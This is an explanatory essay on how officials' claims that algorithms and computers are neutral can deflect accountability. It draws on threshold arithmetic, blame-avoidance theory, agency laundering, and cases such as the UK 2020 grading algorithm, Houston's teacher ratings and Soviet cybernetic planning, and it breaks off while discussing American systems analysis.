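# Political claims of machine neutrality and how they deflect accountability

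## What does it mean to call a machine neutral, and what is accountability?

A neutrality claim is a public statement that a machine or formula decides without bias, interest or political choice. Politicians and officials have made such claims about planning computers, welfare systems, exam grades and the AI minister for public procurement that the Albanian government announced in 2025. People bought each of these systems, wrote or approved its rules, and decided what to do with its output. When a decision is wrong or unjust, some of them may have to answer for it. Whether a neutrality claim helps them avoid answering depends on what "neutral" means and what accountability involves.

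### Rules, scores and thresholds

An algorithm is a finite set of clear rules that solves a problem in a limited number of steps. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, the philosopher Catherine Stinson (2025) adopts this engineering definition and adds that people often use the word more loosely, to mean a whole computer system and the office that runs it. Much of the disagreement about whether algorithms can be biased comes from confusing the two meanings.

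The spam filter SpamAssassin, a free program for mail servers, is an everyday example. It has a long list of rules, each worth some points. According to SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*, the program tests an email against the rules, adds up the points for those that apply, and marks the email as spam if the total reaches a set threshold. Suppose an email gets 2.1 points for an odd link, 1.7 for a subject line in capitals and 1.6 for a doubtful sender, 5.4 in all. The default threshold is 5, so the filter marks it as spam. But the documentation describes 5 as "quite aggressive", suitable for a single user, and advises internet providers to use 8 or 10, either of which would let the same email reach the inbox.

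The total is a score and the cut-off is a threshold. In government, a risk score is a number estimating how likely a case is to involve error or fraud, and officials flag cases that score above the threshold for checking. People set the threshold, and testing alone can't determine exactly where it should be. jmason.ie's *SpamAssassin 'required_score' Thresholds and Accuracy* plots the real emails lost and the spam let through at different settings. It recommends a setting that loses far fewer real emails than it lets through spam, based on the judgement that most people mind losing a real email far more than seeing an advertisement. A benefits agency faces the same choice with higher stakes, because a lower threshold catches more fraud but also puts more honest claimants under investigation.

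An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer makes, wholly or largely, by following rules or a statistical model. The rules can be as simple as a payment formula written into legislation. With a statistical model, a program works out the weights from past cases, which is called machine learning. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, covers this range, as well as systems that only recommend a decision or gather facts for the person who makes it.

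Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision rests solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, applies that test in its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). In one of its examples, an insurer that produces a risk score is only profiling, but setting someone's premium on that score without meaningful human involvement is an automated decision. Human involvement is not meaningful if the person who clicks "approve" lacks the information, time or power to change the result.

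Cybernetics is the study of feedback, in which an animal, a machine or an organisation uses the results of its last action to correct its next one, as a helmsman does when steering a ship. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in a 1948 book. Soviet and Chilean planners drew on the field's ideas.

### Four meanings of "neutral"

Someone who calls a machine neutral may mean that it applies the same rule to everyone, that it has no personal interest in the result, that it has no political values built in, or that it makes no errors. Listeners easily confuse these meanings, and a machine can be neutral in one sense without being neutral in the others.

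Suppose a council has one empty flat and uses a program to rank the applicants. The program gives a household 2 points per child and 1 point per year on the waiting list. A family with three children that has waited one year gets 7 points. A childless couple that has waited eight years gets 8, and the flat. The program applies the same formula to both households, without favouritism or errors. Yet if the council had made a child worth 3 points, the family would have won by 10 to 8. Whether a child should count for two years of waiting or three is a political question that arithmetic cannot settle, and the council answered it when it set the points.

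Now suppose the council's records wrongly show that the couple have waited two years. The program still applies the same rule to everyone and still cannot be bribed, but the couple lose the flat because of the error. Or suppose a councillor whose sister has three children argued for the higher figure. Personal interest has then influenced the design, and the program will apply the result to everyone.

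Milo Phillips-Brown (2023), in *Algorithmic neutrality*, gives a general argument for why the political choice remains. He counts a system as neutral only if values outside its aim play no part in how it delivers results. A search engine aims at relevance. If its owner ranks the company's own shop above more relevant pages, the owner's financial interest has overridden that aim, but the owner could stop doing this. The harder problem is that relevance has several dimensions. Of two web pages about hurricanes, one may have more detail while the other covers a storm that more people care about. Relevance alone does not determine how to weigh detail against prominence, so neither page is more relevant overall. The engine still has to list one first, and some other value has to decide which. Phillips-Brown concludes that complete neutrality is impossible for search engines and for most of the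 algorithmic systems that have power over people's lives. "Need", in the housing example, also has several dimensions and does not determine how to weigh them.

If the council drew the weights by lot, someone would still have to choose which lottery to use. Phillips-Brown illustrates this with a newspaper that can interview only one of six candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If the editor draws among the six individuals, the chance of interviewing a Democrat is one in three. If the editor draws a party first, the chance is one in two, though both lotteries are random.

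The argument has limits. An applicant with more children and a longer wait than everyone else ranks first under any sensible weights, so in clear cases the machine's owners can fairly reply that it only applied the criteria. Some philosophers also dispute that several dimensions must produce ties of this kind. And if a legislature has debated the weights and written them into law, an agency can truthfully call its program neutral in applying that law, though the weights are still a political choice, which voters can see in the law.

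Phillips-Brown calls the impossible kind of neutrality global and contrasts it with local neutrality, which excludes only values of a particular kind. "It has no personal interest" is a local claim, and it can be true because software has no family or finances to benefit. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that AI decision-makers can be free of the personal biases that lead officials into corruption. "It does not favour any party" is also a local claim. It can be true of the designers' intentions even if the system's effects favour some parties. For example, a search engine that gives heavy weight to prominence will push down pages about a little-known party. That party has a fair complaint even though nobody meant to harm it, because a different weighting would have served relevance just as well.

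Stinson describes a real case from 2020, when school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order. The boards fell behind in hiring teachers, so children with surnames at the end of the alphabet waited an extra two weeks for lessons. The pupils whose names began with Z were overwhelmingly Chinese-Canadian. In US census data from 2000, Stinson found that 6.8% of people identifying as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames starting with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of those identifying as white. The boards applied the same rule correctly to every child, and no official stood to gain.

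Stinson uses the case to argue against a view common among AI researchers, which Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, put in 2020 as "ML systems are biased when data is biased". In Toronto the children's surnames were recorded accurately, so correcting the data could not have removed the bias. The same alphabetical order does no harm at a conference registration desk where every queue gets the same service, so whether a uniform rule is fair depends on what people use it to distribute.

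### What accountability requires

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is far narrower than its frequent use as a general word for good government. The actor is an official or an organisation, and the forum might be a parliament, a court, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as damage to an official's reputation from having to explain a failure on television. Scholars disagree over whether the possibility of consequences belongs in the definition. Bovens includes it because without it an official is merely giving out information.

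Bovens's definition excludes several things that governments like to call accountability. Publishing a system's rules is transparency. A forum needs transparency, but publishing the rules does not oblige anyone to appear before a forum. Consulting the public before a launch is participation, because accountability in his sense comes after the fact.

In the case of the flat, the couple complain, and the head of housing has to explain to the council, or to a judge, why a child counts for as much as two years of waiting. Councillors question the answer. They may accept it, or find it unreasonable and order a new ranking, and the head of housing may lose the job. If the head of housing replies that the computer ranked the applicants, the process stalls at the first step, because the reply describes an output but doesn't justify anyone's conduct.

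A machine can print reasons for its decisions, but this does not mean it can answer for them in people's place. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns that AI systems, especially those built on large language models (programs that generate text), can give plausible explanations that do not reflect what actually drove a decision. A deeper problem is that an AI agent cannot experience or take in consequences, so *No One to Blame* (2026) calls accountability directed at one conceptually incomplete. Retraining a faulty system or switching it off may well fix the fault, but the people who bought and configured it still don't have to explain anything. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) therefore places responsibility for everything an agency does on humans who have both room for discretion and a reason to fear punishment. A front-desk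 clerk whom the council can sack, but who cannot alter the ranking, meets only the second condition.

The people a decision harms can also act as a forum, though usually a weak one. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) applies Bovens's model to 43 disputes in which affected people, campaigners, workers or regulators made demands of those who built or used AI. In an Idaho case, the state refused to disclose the formula that set disabled people's care budgets, calling it a trade secret. The plaintiffs then argued that the state had given them no real chance to contest the cuts. This argument won them a court-ordered replacement for the formula in 2017, but the state had still not fully put it in place when Pi and colleagues wrote, some fourteen years into the dispute. The plaintiffs could question the state by themselves, but they needed a court to impose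 anything on it.

### Blame avoidance before and after the fact

Officials who may face consequences have a motive to avoid them. Kent Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones. He traced this to voters' "negativity bias", their tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains. In response, politicians keep awkward subjects off the agenda, look for scapegoats, shift responsibility to others or switch to the popular position. Blame avoidance covers the choices of policy, organisation or wording that people make to escape blame for bad outcomes.

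In a later piece for Brookings, a Washington think tank, Weaver described passing the buck as handing a decision to an unelected body, often a temporary commission. Handing it to a computer looks similar, except that a parliament can summon the members of a commission. Politicians who give a decision away normally also give up the credit if it goes well. Calling the machine neutral may reduce that loss, because a minister can take credit for installing it and still keep some distance from each result.

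People claim that a machine is neutral either in advance, before anyone has established a fault, or later, as an excuse once the harm is plain. In advance, they present the absence of a human decider as a reason for trust, saying that the machine cannot be bribed. Later, they use the same absence as a defence, saying that the computer did it. In one case from Pi and colleagues' study, Air Canada made such an excuse after its chatbot misled a customer, arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions". Some statements fall in between. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut home-care hours for nearly half of the disabled and elderly people who depended on them, and its defenders answered complaints by calling it "much more objective" than human assessors, who might play favourites. They were using an advance claim as a defence, and their reply addressed the assessors'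 motives rather than the size of the cuts.

In August 2020, Boris Johnson, then the UK's prime minister, praised a grading algorithm and then blamed it within a fortnight. The pandemic had stopped school-leavers from sitting exams, so teachers estimated their grades and exam boards adjusted the estimates with an algorithm. It used each student's past test scores and the results of earlier year groups at the same school, and it lowered 39% of the grades. In BloombergQuint's *Boris Johnson Backs England Exam Results Amid Student Anger*, Johnson calls the result "a robust system" that is "dependable for employers". Stinson notes that state-school pupils' grades had tended to fall below their teachers' estimates, while private-school pupils were more likely to see theirs rise. After protests, the government gave way. On 26 August Johnson told students that their grades had been "almost derailed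 by a mutant algorithm", as Tes' *PM blames grading crisis on ‘mutant algorithm’* (2020) reported. The word "mutant" implies that the algorithm went wrong by itself, but it was the same one Johnson had called robust, and someone had decided that it should count a school's past results.

### Telling strategy from sincere belief

Many people who make neutrality claims believe them. Phillips-Brown cites interviews with 51 Facebook employees, among whom the idea of the company as an open, neutral platform was "almost like a religious tenet". If people inside a company can believe this about their own product, a minister can believe it about one the government has bought. A false neutrality claim is therefore weak evidence that the speaker meant to deflect blame. An arrangement that shields officials is also weak evidence of intent, since they may have set it up to save money. Blame avoidance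 that works in advance is especially hard to detect, because no scandal follows to prompt an investigation.

The best evidence of whether an official sincerely believed a system was neutral is what they knew at the time. If a minister had already received a legal opinion or staff warning to the contrary, it is hard to believe the claim was sincere. Courts and public inquiries can force the release of such papers, as a royal commission did over robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised welfare debts by computer. Conduct that contradicts the claim is nearly as strong, such as when an official privately adjusts a threshold to produce more cases and tells the public that nobody chose whom to flag. A change of story is weaker evidence, because an honest person who learns of a fault also changes their story. Secrecy is weaker still, since a supplier may have ordinary commercial reasons for it.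 An official who ordered independent tests, opened the records to critics, and withdrew the claim once errors came to light is more likely to have been sincere.

Even a minister who honestly believed that a system was neutral may have been negligent if they never asked how it worked, and a forum in Bovens's sense is entitled to ask about that too. Stinson separates the question of who is responsible for a biased system from the question of where in the system the bias lies. On responsibility, Stinson uses the philosopher Heather Douglas's distinction between recklessness, which is knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, and negligence, which is failing to notice a risk one should have noticed. Stinson puts the Toronto school boards in a grey area because it is hard to say whether they should have foreseen the effects of an alphabetical queue. Johnson's two remarks on the exam grades shifted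 blame onto software, but they do not show whether he planned this, had come to believe what he said, or had never asked how the grades were calculated.

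## How can calling a machine neutral shift blame from the people who chose it?

When a benefits agency uses a computer to pick out claims that may contain errors, officials decide what it should look for, such as overpayments only or underpayments as well. They choose the data, which determines whether a late form or a change of address can count against a claimant. They approve the rule or statistical model that turns the data into a risk score, and they set the score at which a claim is flagged. Each of these choices affects which claimants investigators contact.

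The agency then describes the choices as technical, calling the goal "accuracy" and the threshold a setting that the supplier recommended. Every morning the program sends front-line staff a list of flagged claims. A woman on the list asks why the agency is investigating her, and a clerk truthfully replies that the computer selected her and that he has no power to remove her. Her member of parliament raises the case with the minister, who replies, also truthfully, that no official picked her out and that the program treats everyone alike. Parliament could have questioned an official's decision, but the minister has said there was none. The people who chose the goal, the data, the model and the threshold have still not explained their choices.

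### Choosing the threshold

The threshold can look like the most technical of these choices because it is only a number. Suppose 100,000 people claim the benefit and 2,000 of the claims contain an error. At a lower threshold, the program flags 80% of the claims with errors and 10% of the correct ones. At a higher threshold, it flags 50% of the claims with errors and 2% of the correct ones.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
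| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims flagged | 11,400 | 2,960 |
| Flagged claims that contain an error | 1,600 (14%) | 1,000 (34%) |
| Correct claims flagged | 9,800 | 1,960 |
| Errors missed | 400 | 1,000 |

Even at the higher threshold, about two out of three flagged claims are correct. Correct claims outnumber incorrect ones by 49 to 1, so even a small share of them is a large number. Moving to the lower threshold catches 600 more errors and puts 7,840 more people with correct claims under investigation, about 13 for each additional error caught.

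As with the spam filter, testing cannot settle whether that is a good exchange, and neither can the agency's accounts. Suppose each check costs the agency $40 and each error it finds saves $1,000. The lower threshold requires 8,440 more checks, which cost $337,600, and the 600 extra errors save $600,000, so the agency gains $262,400. But this sum leaves out the trouble that an investigation causes people with correct claims. If that trouble is valued at $34 per person, the gain disappears and the higher threshold is better. That figure may be too high if an investigation means one phone call, but it is far too low if the agency stops payments until it has finished. Staff can calculate the consequences of any figure, but choosing one is a political judgement about how much public money matters compared with the burden on claimants.

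Overall accuracy, the share of all claims that the program classifies correctly, is no better as a guide. It is 89.8% at the lower threshold and 97% at the higher. A minister could announce that the program is 97% accurate even though most of the people it flags have correct claims. A program that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate.

Some of the work is technical. A model that caught 80% of the errors and wrongly flagged only 2% of the other claims would beat both options in the table, and nobody would need to debate the choice. The choice becomes political when catching more errors means flagging more people who made none.

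### Why officials present a choice as technical

Once an agency has picked a program's threshold, it can quote the resulting error rate as if it were a fixed property of the program. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tumour-detection program that engineers promise will be 94% accurate, and that is 94% accurate in use. If it misses a patient's tumour, the engineers can answer that it is performing exactly as expected. That is true, but it doesn't explain to the patient why people decided that 94% was good enough.

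Northpointe used a subtler version of this defence. The company sold COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending, and in 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that its scores were racially biased. According to Cooper and colleagues, Northpointe replied that different mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible, and pointed to one by which COMPAS showed no bias. The incompatibility does limit what any designer can do, but it doesn't explain why the company preferred that definition to the one by which its program did badly.

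Suppliers encourage the idea that no human judgement is involved. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) points out that suppliers sometimes sell systems as a cure for human bias, although the systems often learn from records of biased people's decisions.

Officials may also want a number for their own protection. According to Surfing Complexity's *Book review* (2024), the historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* that a field's reliance on quantitative methods is a sign of political weakness rather than maturity. Porter contrasts this with high-energy physics, where, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *In Numbers We Trust*, leading researchers rely on detailed personal judgements of which colleagues to trust and leave the more rule-bound work to people of lower status. A benefits official cannot ask the public for that kind of trust.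 Strangers suspect the official of favouritism or softness, and "the formula gave this result" is a better defence than "I thought it best". That defence can protect a careless official from fair criticism as easily as it can protect an honest one from unfair suspicion.

Politicians have similar reasons, and acted on them long before governments used risk scores. Kent Weaver tested his theory of blame avoidance on indexation, the automatic adjustment of payments for inflation. In *Automatic Government*, Weaver (1988) reported that programs making up more than a third of the US federal budget were indexed. Without indexation, members of Congress could have voted for a popular pension increase every election year and taken the credit. Weaver argues that they gave up this chance because they cared more about avoiding blame for unpopular decisions, and indexation kept those votes off the agenda.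 Politicians may therefore value an automatic rule because it takes a decision out of their hands, even when they lose something by it.

In *The Blame Game*, Christopher Hood sorts blame avoidance into three kinds of strategy. Presentational strategies try to shape public opinion through spin, media management or silence. Agency strategies move formal responsibility to someone else, and policy strategies change what an organisation does so that it makes fewer decisions it could be blamed for. The benefits agency could use all three at once. Calling the program neutral is presentational, hiring a contractor to run it is an agency strategy, and replacing case-by-case judgement with a fixed score is a policy strategy. A neutrality claim therefore protects officials better when they have also changed who does the work and how.

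Hinterleitner and Sager (2016), in *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance*, explain that policy strategies make a problem less likely to reach the political agenda, while agency strategies prepare for that possibility by increasing the number of people who could take the blame. Their example is an official who decides on early parole for dangerous prisoners and relies on an expert commission to back up the decision. A risk score can serve the same purpose. Hinterleitner and Sager add that only someone with formal authority can reorganise responsibility this way, so a minister or agency head, but not a front-line clerk, can arrange this protection.

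Parole officials also consult experts for their knowledge. Boerbaitz, in *The Blame Game*, a review of Hood's book of the same title, objects that such mixed motives make Hood's theory hard to apply. Delegating a task can improve a service as well as deflect blame, and outsiders can rarely find out which result the official wanted. Hood's answer is that the official's intention doesn't always matter, since a reorganisation can do both. He also thinks that blame games can benefit the public by helping to establish who is responsible.

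### When staff lose the power to depart from a rule

A neutrality claim would be less convincing if the clerk could still overrule the program. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how Dutch officials lost that power over student grants. Officials once had wide discretion to judge whether an applicant was gifted and poor enough and to estimate the income of parents who kept no proper accounts. They sometimes phoned students to ask how they were getting on. From the mid-1960s the department began to use computers, first to store information and print decisions. As the computers took over more of the work, the department had to set formal criteria for matters officials had previously judged themselves, partly because a program can handle a step only if everyone does it the same way.

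In a street-level bureaucracy, the staff who meet the public have discretion. Bovens and Zouridis describe a change to a "system-level" bureaucracy, in which software designers and system analysts are the key actors. That discretion moved to people whom claimants never meet, and their decisions affect more people. A harsh clerk can treat the few hundred people on one caseload badly, but whoever chooses the lower threshold in the table sends investigators after 9,800 people with correct claims.

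Automation doesn't always reduce staff to messengers. In *Automation and discretion*, de Boer and Raaphorst (2023) studied 549 Dutch inspectors and found that automation reduced their discretion. But the inspectors became both more legalistic and more accommodating in enforcing the rules, and their sense of having less discretion did not explain the change. An inspector on site can still choose how to deal with the person in front of them. The benefits clerk is in a worse position because the program has made its selection before the clerk sees the case.

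### Decisions that nobody seems to have made

In *The Unaccountability Machine*, the economist Dan Davies calls this kind of arrangement an accountability sink. An organisation hands its decisions to a complicated rule book or a set of standard procedures, and when something goes wrong nobody can find the source of the mistake. Davies also proposes a law of accountability, quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, that people are accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. The clerk cannot change the list, so the woman has complained to the wrong person, and the official who can change the threshold may never hear of her.

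An accountability sink can form without any plan to avoid blame. 250bpm's *Accountability sinks* gives the example of a couple who are tired of quarrelling over the dishes and agree to take weekly turns. When one of them falls ill, the dishes pile up, and the other doesn't feel responsible because it isn't their turn. The couple wrote the rota themselves and either could propose changing it, but both now treat it as fixed.

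A minister who signs a contract giving the supplier sole control over the software remains accountable for signing it, because the minister could have refused. Applying Davies's law only to the present moment would miss this and let the minister escape accountability. It is therefore useful to ask who set up an accountability sink and whether that person could have done it differently.

Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) argues that in some automated systems the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and so protects the technology's reputation. In 1979 the nuclear plant at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a partial meltdown after operators misread the situation and shut off the backup pumps. Within two weeks a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times*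 read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The operators had made serious mistakes, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and had kept the reactor running.

A neutrality claim can have the same effect in an office. If the public believes the program is fair and accurate, a wrong result looks like the fault of the clerk who entered the data or the claimant who filled in the form.

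Elish gives a counter-example, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. When a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine delivered a dose but indicated that it had not. The press did not blame the technicians, who had no means of seeing the fault. By the time newspapers reported the accidents, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators are most at risk of becoming crumple zones when an accident is sudden and public and they could see that something was wrong.

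The *New York Times* blamed a "Computer Mistake" in its headline on the Therac-25. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned about this kind of explanation in *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996), which identifies four barriers to accountability. The first, which she called the problem of many hands, is that so many people build a system that nobody can say whose fault an error was. The others are that programmers excuse errors as inevitable bugs, software companies own their products but refuse liability for them, and people use the computer as a scapegoat. Nissenbaum used the Therac-25 as a case of many hands, since the people behind it ranged from programmers to company executives.

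Computers make plausible scapegoats because they now do work that people in responsible positions used to do. Customers who once blamed the bank manager for refusing a loan now blame the program that refuses it. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The bullet did cause the injury, but it had no intentions, and people tend to stop looking for other causes once they have found one.

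### When using a machine becomes agency laundering

Officials have to delegate most of their work, so it can't always be wrong to let a program decide. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham offer a test for when it is wrong. They start with a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject. The chair has the authority to do this but fears the anger of the colleagues who teach it. So the chair appoints a committee of people known to want the same thing, and when the colleagues protest, replies that it was the committee's decision.

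On their definition, someone launders their agency when five things are true:

1. The person is morally responsible for some matter.
2. The person gives a process, a machine or another person a part in causing what happens.
3. The person credits it, openly or by implication, with qualities such as relevance, reliability or neutrality.
4. This hides how far the person caused the result.
5. As a result, the person fails to give an adequate account of it.

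A neutrality claim supplies the third condition, but it is not enough by itself, as a second version of the story shows. This chair also wants the subject gone and expects the committee to agree, but sets up the committee out of a sincere belief that the department should be run democratically. The only decision this chair needs to explain is the decision to hold a vote, and colleagues can ask about it. The first chair owes them an explanation for rigging the committee, but has made it hard for them to know that they should ask.

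Rubel and colleagues apply the test to schools in Houston, Texas. In 2012 the school district set out to dismiss its least effective teachers. It rated teachers with EVAAS, a private company's program for estimating each teacher's contribution to pupils' test results, and in the first three years it removed between 20% and 25% of those with the lowest rating. Teachers could not check their scores, because the company kept the program secret. The district also refused to correct mistakes, explaining that to change one teacher's score it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's. The teachers sued, and in 2017 a federal court agreed that the district had violated their right to due process.

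The district defended EVAAS as a reliable measure of pupils' progress, but that progress depends on far more than their teacher. The American Statistical Association had warned in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a small effect on such test results, and that rankings of teachers by this method are unstable. Rubel and colleagues conclude that the district laundered its agency, because it told teachers they were ineffective without having established this. The district never hid its decision to use the scores, so Houston is a less clear case than the rigged committee. But it did obscure the step from "pupils made little progress" to "this teacher is bad", which was its own judgement and the one it needed to defend.

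Courts can use COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, without shifting blame to it. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to crimes connected with a drive-by shooting, and a Wisconsin judge who had mentioned his high COMPAS score gave him a sentence in the maximum range. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the judge had given other, independent reasons for it. It also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, so a Wisconsin judge cannot defend a sentence by pointing to the score. Loomis may still have had good grounds to object to the program, but he knew that the judge was responsible for his sentence.

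Agency laundering doesn't require an intent to deceive. Rubel and colleagues argue that Facebook laundered its agency when its automated system offered advertisers a category of users called "Jew hater", whether the company knew of the problem or was merely negligent. The concept is therefore easier to apply to governments than Hood's, because a critic doesn't have to prove what an official wanted. But a finding of agency laundering doesn't show that anyone planned to avoid blame.

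Even a court that rejects the claim of neutrality may find the underlying choice hard to review. *The Tale of Two Automated States* explains that judges are used to deciding whether an official exercised discretion unreasonably. If an agency describes its policy as the best option according to the data, the judge first has to establish that there was discretion to review, and then has to separate legitimate political choices from unreasonable ones built into the system's settings.

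### When a fixed rule exposes the people behind it

Written rules can also make officials easier to hold accountable. When Dutch officials awarded student grants case by case, they might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, according to Bovens and Zouridis. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. Students might never learn of such reasons, and parliament was even less likely to. If a computer program had subtracted a fixed sum from every girl's grant, the prejudice would have been visible in its rules, and any journalist who read them could have asked the minister to defend it.

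Porter makes a related point in *The Greatest Number*, a Triple Canopy interview. He says people with discretion may respond to the suffering of those near them, which is especially bad for anyone they see as different. He would still let professionals temper the rules with judgement. The blogger Andy Masley goes further in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*. He argues that faults in a big company's software are easier to identify than faults spread among many people, that the public can pressure the company, and that software is easier to reprogram than people are. His main example is ChatGPT, which has a famous owner and constant press attention, whereas a risk score that a contractor runs for a benefits office usually has neither.

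Whether people can hold a rule's makers responsible depends first on whether outsiders can examine the rule. The alphabetical queue for online lessons in Toronto was simple enough for a critic with census data to work out whom it disadvantaged. The Houston teachers could not do this with a secret formula. Even publishing a statistical model's formula may not help much, since few people could tell from thousands of weights how it will treat them. Publishing the results at each threshold is more useful. That takes some effort, because an agency that checks only flagged claims never learns how many errors it has missed. To know that 2,000 of 100,000 claims contain an error, it has to check a random sample.

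The formulas for indexation were written into law, where anyone could read them, but they still spared politicians a vote each year. Responsibility for a rule is more likely to be clear if a named official has to approve it, can change it, and must regularly defend it before a parliament or a court. Responsibility is more likely to be hidden if a supplier keeps the rule secret, several organisations share control of it, and the people it harms don't know that a program selected them or that others have the same complaint.

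In that second situation, the public may know little about the program beyond the claim that it is neutral. A member of parliament who has heard only that claim doesn't know that the agency had a choice of thresholds. With the figures for both, the member could ask the minister why the agency chose to investigate 9,800 people with correct claims when it could have investigated 1,960.

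## Did Soviet and American computer planners claim to stand above politics?

Soviet scientists claimed to stand above politics in the 1950s and 1960s, when they recommended computers to a government that conducted most of its business in ideological language. American analysts were usually more careful. But in 1974 New York City officials relied on a computer model when they had to defend closing fire companies in poor districts before a federal judge.

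### How cybernetics came into favour

In the early 1950s, Soviet journalists and philosophers attacked cybernetics, the study of feedback, as a capitalist invention. The 1954 edition of an official philosophical dictionary called it a "reactionary pseudoscience". The campaign was awkward because the Soviet military was building computers at the time. In 1955, two years after Stalin's death, the mathematicians Sergei Sobolev and Aleksei Lyapunov and the military engineer Anatoly Kitov defended the field in the country's leading philosophy journal. The Communist Party soon accepted it. The historian Slava Gerovitch recounts in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* that a group of mathematicians, economists and linguists published the collection *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism* in October 1961, just in time for the opening of a Party congress.

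Gerovitch's 2002 book *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* explains why cybernetics appealed to Soviet scholars. They had to argue in a political vocabulary whose meanings shifted with the Party line, and a label such as "idealist" could end a career. Cybernetics gave them words like "information", "control" and "algorithm", which they could define exactly and try out on a machine. Since a computer can't run a vague instruction, a theory written as a program seemed free of ideology.

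This neutrality claim did some good. Lyapunov used cybernetics to shelter research in genetics, which the followers of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had suppressed on political grounds. But once the Party had adopted the new vocabulary, officials could use it to make their existing policies sound better, and Gerovitch argues that it became another official jargon.

### Glushkov's national network

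Kitov proposed a national computer network for the economy in 1959. According to *A lost cyber utopia* (2020), he wanted to link machines at large factories and government agencies, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, never backed him. Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, took up the idea in the early 1960s. His plan, OGAS (the All-State Automated System), was meant partly to make managers' decisions less biased.

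In the Soviet economy, officials in Moscow decided what each factory should make and who should supply it. The reports they worked from passed up through the ministries and were often late or false. *How Not to Network a Nation* (Peters, 2016) describes Glushkov's plan for a main computer centre in Moscow, up to 200 regional centres and up to 20,000 local sites. Factories would have entered their stocks, output and orders. The computers would then have checked whether the plan was feasible, for example whether the mills could make the steel that the tractor plants needed, and recalculated it when something changed.

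A computer could also look for the best plan using linear programming, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich devised in 1939. Suppose a ministry has 1,200 tonnes of steel and 1,200 units of labour. A tractor takes 4 tonnes and 2 units, and a bus takes 2 tonnes and 4 units, so the ministry can make 300 tractors, 300 buses, or 200 of each. If it values them equally, the best plan is 200 of each, worth 400 points against 300 for making only one kind. If it counts a tractor as worth three buses, the best plan is 300 tractors, worth 900 points against 800 for 200 of each. As with the points for the council flat, someone has to set these values first, and in the Soviet Union the Party leadership did.

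Glushkov had to make political concessions. He wanted to replace cash with electronic payments, but the president of the Academy of Sciences advised him to leave that out because it would cause trouble.

The ministries resisted OGAS mainly because information gave them power. A factory manager who hid some of his stock and exaggerated his needs could get an easier target, and his ministry could do the same with the planners above it. Computers that took figures directly from the factory floor would have exposed both. The ministries also disagreed about who would run the network. In October 1970 the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed the full plan in the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, which approved a much smaller version. The ministries then built separate systems that often could not exchange data. In ASEEES's *An Interview with Benjamin Peters*, Peters says that technocratic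 reformers struggled to account for these informal interests. *A lost cyber utopia* quotes Gerovitch as saying that the cyberneticians wanted to reform the government with "a technological tool whose uses the government itself defined".

The scientists were making their claim to the Party leadership, and no minister escaped blame through that claim, because the national network was never used to make a decision. If Glushkov had succeeded, factory managers would have found it harder to deceive Moscow, but the planners there would still not have had to answer to voters or an independent court for the value they put on a bus. Peters told CaMP Anthropology that the designers of OGAS, a little like those of Chile's Cybersyn, pictured their network as a nervous system for the nation. In that picture, the factories report to a brain that nobody questions.

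### Systems analysis and the American defence budget

American planners used similar mathematics under the name of systems analysis. An analyst states an objective, lists the ways of achieving it, estimates the cost and effect of each, and compares them on a single measure. Suppose the Air Force wants 100 missiles to survive an enemy attack. If ordinary missiles cost $10 million each and half would survive, it needs 200, which cost $2 billion. If missiles in concrete silos cost $15 million each and 80% would survive, it needs 125, which cost $1.875 billion, so the silos are the better buy.

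Robert McNamara brought the method into the Pentagon when he became defence secretary in 1961. Until then the Army, Navy and Air Force had drawn up their own budgets, and the secretary had largely divided a fixed total among them. Alain Enthoven, who ran McNamara's analysis office, and his colleague Wayne Smith argued in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971) that the secretary should decide by explicit criteria of the national interest, not by compromise between the services. They presented analysis as an aid to judgement and wanted analysts to state their assumptions so that opponents could attack those assumptions.

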